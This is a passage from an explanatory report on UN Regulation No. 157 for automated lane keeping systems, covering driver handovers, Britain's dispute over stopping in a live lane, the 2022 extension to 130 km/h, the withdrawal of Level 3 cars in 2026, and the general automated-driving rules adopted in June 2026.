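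A more basic difficulty is that when the system finds that a driver is unavailable, it asks that same driver to take control. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to check where the driver is looking during the handover, but sets no limit on how sleepy they may be. The TRL team considered an alternative in which the car refuses to hand over to a driver who is too drowsy, and stops if it reaches the limits of its operation. This would make the handover safer, but more cars would stop on motorways.

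### The British dispute over stopping in lane

Stopping on a motorway was already controversial in Britain. The Department for Transport ran a call for evidence from 18 August to 27 October 2020, mainly on whether cars approved under Regulation No. 157 would count as automated under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that Act, a vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The answer mattered to insurers because they must compensate the victims of collisions involving automated vehicles.

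The Department for Transport proposed that a car must be able to do five things safely with nobody monitoring it: follow the traffic rules, avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid, show consideration for others, avoid putting itself where it would cause a collision, and detect when it is outside its limits. The government had doubts about the fourth requirement because a car that stops in a live lane could cause congestion or be hit from behind.

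Stopping on a motorway carriageway is an offence in Britain, with exceptions for breakdowns, illness and other emergencies. As a remedy, the department proposed also exempting drivers whose car stopped for no good reason while the system was on. Drivers who ignored a transition demand when they were able to respond could still be prosecuted, which would give them a reason to take over and so make in-lane stops rare.

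The threat of prosecution may persuade a driver who wants to finish a film to take over, but it has little effect on one who has fallen asleep, and it does not make the stopped car any safer. In a dense jam, a stationary car is mostly a nuisance. The risk grows when the jam clears and traffic returns to the British limit of 70 mph (112 km/h). At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs more than 140 m to stop.

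The call for evidence raised other doubts about driving without supervision. The regulation did not explicitly require rear-facing sensors, so a car might not notice a police vehicle signalling from behind. It also did not require the technical service to check that the car could read speed limits on overhead gantries. The car had to stop after a detectable collision, but the regulation set no standard for detecting one, and the car might not detect a light knock to a passing motorcyclist.

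Thatcham Research and the Association of British Insurers publicly opposed the plan in October 2020. They argued that an ALKS was a driver assistance system because it relied on the driver to take back control, and that calling it automated would mislead drivers and endanger lives. They also objected that it could not move to a safer place and would stop in a live lane.

The insurers had a financial interest in the definition, but their point about the live lane was strong, and the government had made much the same point. The insurers' claim that the system relies on the driver is less convincing, because the car stops without help if nobody responds. The main weakness is where it stops, since a competent driver who felt ill would try to reach the hard shoulder.

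People involved in drafting the regulation knew about this problem. GlobalAutoRegs lists an analysis of lane changes during minimum risk manoeuvres that the carmakers' association OICA submitted in February 2020. According to a later GRVA session report, the British expert was working on a proposal to allow these lane changes. The 2022 amendments required cars capable of them to change lanes when necessary to reach the safest available stopping place.

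The British government answered in April 2021 that cars with an ALKS could be legally defined as self-driving if they had approval for Great Britain and no evidence cast doubt on their ability to drive themselves. Thatcham Research and the insurers repeated their objections. The Highway Code changed in July 2022 to let people in listed self-driving cars watch the built-in screen, but using a handheld phone remained illegal. That distinction fits the TRL findings on handheld items.

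Approval under Regulation No. 157 does not automatically put a car on the British list. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), Britain's approval authority, reviews each case, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026. VCA expects approved cars designed for use in the United Kingdom to qualify, but it first checks for adequate evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated the system in Great Britain. It also asks how investigators can download the data recorder's entries and how long the car keeps them. A manufacturer that wants to add the system to cars already on the road through a software update must explain how it will get each owner's consent and tell them to inform their insurer.

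The VCA states that the review does not affect Britain's duty to recognise foreign approvals under the 1958 Agreement. A car can therefore hold a valid approval and still not count as self-driving under British law.

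## The dispute over the narrow scope and what followed

Within three months of adopting UN Regulation No. 157, governments were discussing how to lift its 60 km/h speed limit and its restrictions to a single lane and to passenger cars. The regulation still restricts the systems to divided motorways closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

### Why the first version was so narrow

In 2016 the group working on automated steering planned a limit of 130 km/h for Category E, the most advanced of its five categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal working group* (2016). Category E was not the same as Level 3, but the figure suggests that the group did not start from 60 km/h. By July 2019 it was drafting a rule for "low-speed ALKS", as the document titles in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* (2019) show.

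When the carmakers' association OICA later proposed adding heavy vehicles, it explained that the experts had agreed to start with passenger cars to meet their deadline (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*). Time pressure may also explain the in-lane stop. In September 2019 GRVA agreed that a car could change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, and Japan's expert asked whether the group should write tests for this (GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019)). But the text that WP.29 adopted nine months later kept the car in its lane.

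The regulation gives no specific reason for the 60 km/h limit. The introduction to the March 2023 United Nations text says only that the limit applied "in a first step". But a slow first step is easy to justify. Vehicles in a traffic jam move in the same direction at similar speeds, and the barrier keeps out oncoming and crossing traffic, so there are fewer situations to test. No authority had yet approved a car under rules like these, and because of mutual recognition, one authority's mistake could put a faulty system on the roads of more than 50 countries.

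The argument against the narrow scope is that it allowed very little. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, describes a system built to the original text as "primarily a traffic jam assistant". When the jam clears, the driver has to take over or stay at 60 km/h while lorries overtake. A low speed limit therefore makes each drive safer but adds handovers, which carry their own risks. The text also covered only one use, so every extension needed its own draft, vote and six-month wait.

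For a first regulation, caution was the better choice. It was a weaker reason for staying at 60 km/h once authorities had some experience.

### The debate of September 2020

In September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and, in a second paper, allowing lane changes. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), the experts from eleven delegations, including China, France, Italy, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, were "rather supportive".

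Switzerland opposed the higher speed as counterproductive because it was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States supported neither proposal. They objected to the order of work, citing the framework document in which WP.29 had set its priorities for automated driving. The report does not record them arguing that 130 km/h would be unsafe. Of the three, only Japan had a vote under the 1958 Agreement.

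The European Commission instead saw a need for a regulation on motorway automation in general. The expert from SAFE, a non-governmental participant, agreed and asked for a clear roadmap. The expert also warned that Level 3 technology was challenging for authorities and technical services to assess.

GRVA referred the question to the committee that coordinates WP.29's work, and a special interest group with a British co-chair took it up. By February 2021 the opposition had softened. The American expert accepted work on heavy vehicles, higher speeds and emergency lane changes, but wanted to leave "convenience" lane changes, such as overtaking, to the group writing general requirements for automated vehicles. Japan supported the work but called the timetable ambitious.

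France thought the timetable ambitious but necessary. Its expert also pointed out that owners replace their tyres, some with winter tyres, so a car may not brake as well in use as in the approval tests. The group had not discussed this problem. By that autumn its draft included strategies for reducing speed when braking or detection range was impaired.

### Heavy vehicles, lane changes and 130 km/h

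WP.29 first extended the regulation in November 2021, to trucks, buses and coaches, still at up to 60 km/h. Prime Mover reported that the truck makers Mercedes-Benz, Scania and Volvo helped with the technical work. The new provisions allowed for the weaker brakes of heavy vehicles and required sensors to cover the full length of a tractor and its trailer.

WP.29 adopted the amendments in June 2022, and they took effect on 4 January 2023. They raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h but required systems that operate above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that a car whose driver does not respond can try to reach the hard shoulder. This answers much of the British objection to stopping in a live lane, but a system limited to 60 km/h may still stop the car there.

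In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car normally waits at least 3 seconds before it starts to change lanes. It signals with its indicators instead of its hazard lights, and it should not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the line.

An ordinary lane change needs a reason, such as a slower vehicle ahead, and the limit on the other driver's braking is stricter, at 3 m/s². If the sensors detect no approaching vehicle, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

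Suppose an ALKS car is following a lorry at 80 km/h on a German motorway without a speed limit and starts to change lanes. An unseen car is approaching from behind in the next lane at 160 km/h, and its driver starts braking 0.4 s after the ALKS car begins to cross the line. The gap shrinks by 9 m before the braking starts and by 82 m during it, and the regulation requires a final gap of one second's travel, or 22 m. The ALKS car therefore needs to detect vehicles about 113 m behind it. If the other car were doing 200 km/h, the distance would be about 220 m.

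A supplement adopted in June 2025 addressed this gap. It limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). It also keeps the heaviest trucks and buses from changing into lanes with no general speed limit. All 37 parties present voted for it.

The 2022 amendments also let a suitably equipped car cross its lane markings to swerve around a danger, pass an obstacle that partly blocks the lane, or help form a corridor for emergency vehicles. Above 60 km/h, the amended regulation no longer requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, only to use strategies that reduce the chance of a collision.

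Approvals under the original text are losing their guaranteed acceptance in two stages. Since 1 September 2023, countries have been allowed to reject any such approval first issued after that date. They must accept older ones until 1 September 2027, after which they may reject those too. An authority can still grant approvals under the original text, but a manufacturer can no longer count on selling a car approved that way in other countries.

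### What speed costs in sensing

Because braking distance rises with the square of the speed, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs almost five times as much distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h. The 2022 amendments raise the required forward detection range accordingly.

| Maximum speed | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Minimum detection range | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 27.8 m | 46 m | 1.1 s |
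| 80 km/h | 49.4 m | 60 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 77.2 m | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 130.4 m | 150 m | 0.5 s |

The last column shows the remaining distance divided by the speed. A system at 130 km/h has half as much time as one at 60 km/h, even though a crash would be far worse. Half a second is still workable because the regulation defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object and send a control signal. The remaining time is mainly for the brakes to build up force.

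The margin depends on good grip. If a wet road and worn tyres allowed braking of only 3.5 m/s², a car with a 150 m range would have to slow to about 110 km/h to be sure of stopping. The amendments require the system to make this adjustment, and the technical service must approve how it does so.

### The cars that reached customers

Honda put the first Level 3 car on the market under Japan's national rules rather than Regulation No. 157. Japan's transport ministry approved the Traffic Jam Pilot in the Honda Legend in November 2020, before the UN regulation took effect. Honda offered only 100 of the cars, on lease, from March 2021.

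Mercedes-Benz began selling cars with Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (Jones, 2024) gives the European price as €5,000 to €7,000 for three years. Germany's approval authority cleared the system for 95 km/h at the end of 2024, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Only the amended text allows that speed, for which it requires a detection range of at least 82.5 m.

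BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series. It worked at up to 60 km/h and cost about €6,000, although BMWBLOG found a list price of €5,110. It did not work in roadworks, rain or wintry conditions below 3 °C.

Sales figures are scarce. Mercedes-Benz would not give Jones any, but California's vehicle registry showed that 65 cars with Drive Pilot were available for sale in the state by April 2024 and that one had been sold. The system had been on sale in the United States only since December, under state permits unrelated to Regulation No. 157. It cost $2,500 a year and worked only by day, on certain motorways, below 40 mph (64 km/h). One sale is too little evidence to judge demand, particularly in Germany.

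### The retreat of 2026

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz confirmed that the updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system with little benefit for customers, and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Dnistran adds in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes-Benz had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), because Luminar had not met the terms. WardsAuto reported that, for the American market, the company also cited the difficulty of getting approval state by state.

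BMW dropped its system from the updated 7 Series a few weeks later, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. In March its head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable". He added that BMW would return to higher levels of automation once it had a workable business model. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of high costs, complex validation and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global (2026).

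The two German makers turned to systems that the driver supervises. BMW's replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW charges €1,450 for it in the iX3, about a quarter of the price of Personal Pilot, and can use the system's approval in 60 countries. Mercedes-Benz received approval for its own supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, in November 2026 and plans to offer it from early 2027 (Autohaus' *Autonomes Fahren*).

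The UN rule for such cars is Regulation No. 171 on Driver Control Assistance Systems, in force since 22 September 2024. It treats them as Level 2, so the driver stays responsible. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the car must stop.

Regulation No. 171 can set less demanding technical requirements because a person is always watching. It accepts that a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules and relies on the driver to follow those the system can't. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also acknowledges that this arrangement has a weakness, because the better a system works, the more its driver trusts it and the less closely they supervise it. Sensors can detect when a driver looks away but cannot directly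 detect when the driver's mind wanders.

### How far the regulation was to blame

Until January 2023, the regulation restricted Drive Pilot to 60 km/h. S&P Global lists limited usefulness and regular deactivation among the reasons early Level 3 systems disappointed customers, and a low speed limit contributes to both.

The legal limit explained much less of the systems' narrow scope once the regulation allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. BMW launched a 60 km/h system more than a year after that change, and Mercedes-Benz stopped at 95 km/h. The regulation also does not ban driving in rain or below 3 °C. It requires a system to recognise its own operating limits, which were narrow for BMW's system.

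The regulation still made higher speeds expensive, since a faster car needs longer-range sensors and must be able to change lanes if the driver doesn't respond. But much of the cost comes from Level 3 itself, because when nobody is watching the road, the car has to keep driving safely after a part fails. WardsAuto reports that turning Mercedes-Benz's new supervised system into a Level 3 one would mainly mean adding backup steering, braking and power supplies. A looser regulation could have left out the requirement to respond safely to failures, but it would have allowed unsafe cars.

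Liability may also have mattered, although neither company gave it as a reason. A supervised car is attractive to a manufacturer because the driver is responsible for mistakes.

The remaining explanation is weak demand, which both companies did cite. Their statements are credible, because a carmaker has little to gain from announcing that customers did not want an expensive option. But customers turned down a costly system that worked mostly in traffic jams and good weather. Their refusal is weak evidence of whether they would want a car that could drive itself at 130 km/h, such as the one Mercedes-Benz is developing.

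### The general rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The rules consist of a UN regulation under the 1958 Agreement and a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. WP.29 also amended about 90 existing regulations so they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

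The new rules center on a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then continue to monitor and report the vehicle's performance in use. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

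Regulation No. 157 also includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety argument, but adds fixed figures that anybody can check, such as those in the cut-in formula. Under the new approach, the manufacturer would identify the cut-ins its vehicle is likely to meet and present evidence that the vehicle handles them safely, and the authority would judge that evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

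The new rules remove the main objection to Regulation No. 157, that it was written for one use. A manufacturer can propose an automated city taxi or motorway lorry without waiting for an amendment. However, more depends on the skill of the approval authority. The motoring federation FIA called the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

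Regulation No. 157 probably remains in force alongside them. A new regulation under the 1958 Agreement does not by itself cancel an older one, and the June 2026 announcements do not mention a repeal.

The new regulation under the 1958 Agreement would take effect in about January 2027 if it follows the same timetable as Regulation No. 157. UN News expected the new rules to take effect in roughly a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026, but for this regulation those dates do not fit the treaty's six-month objection period. The global technical regulation binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into its own law.
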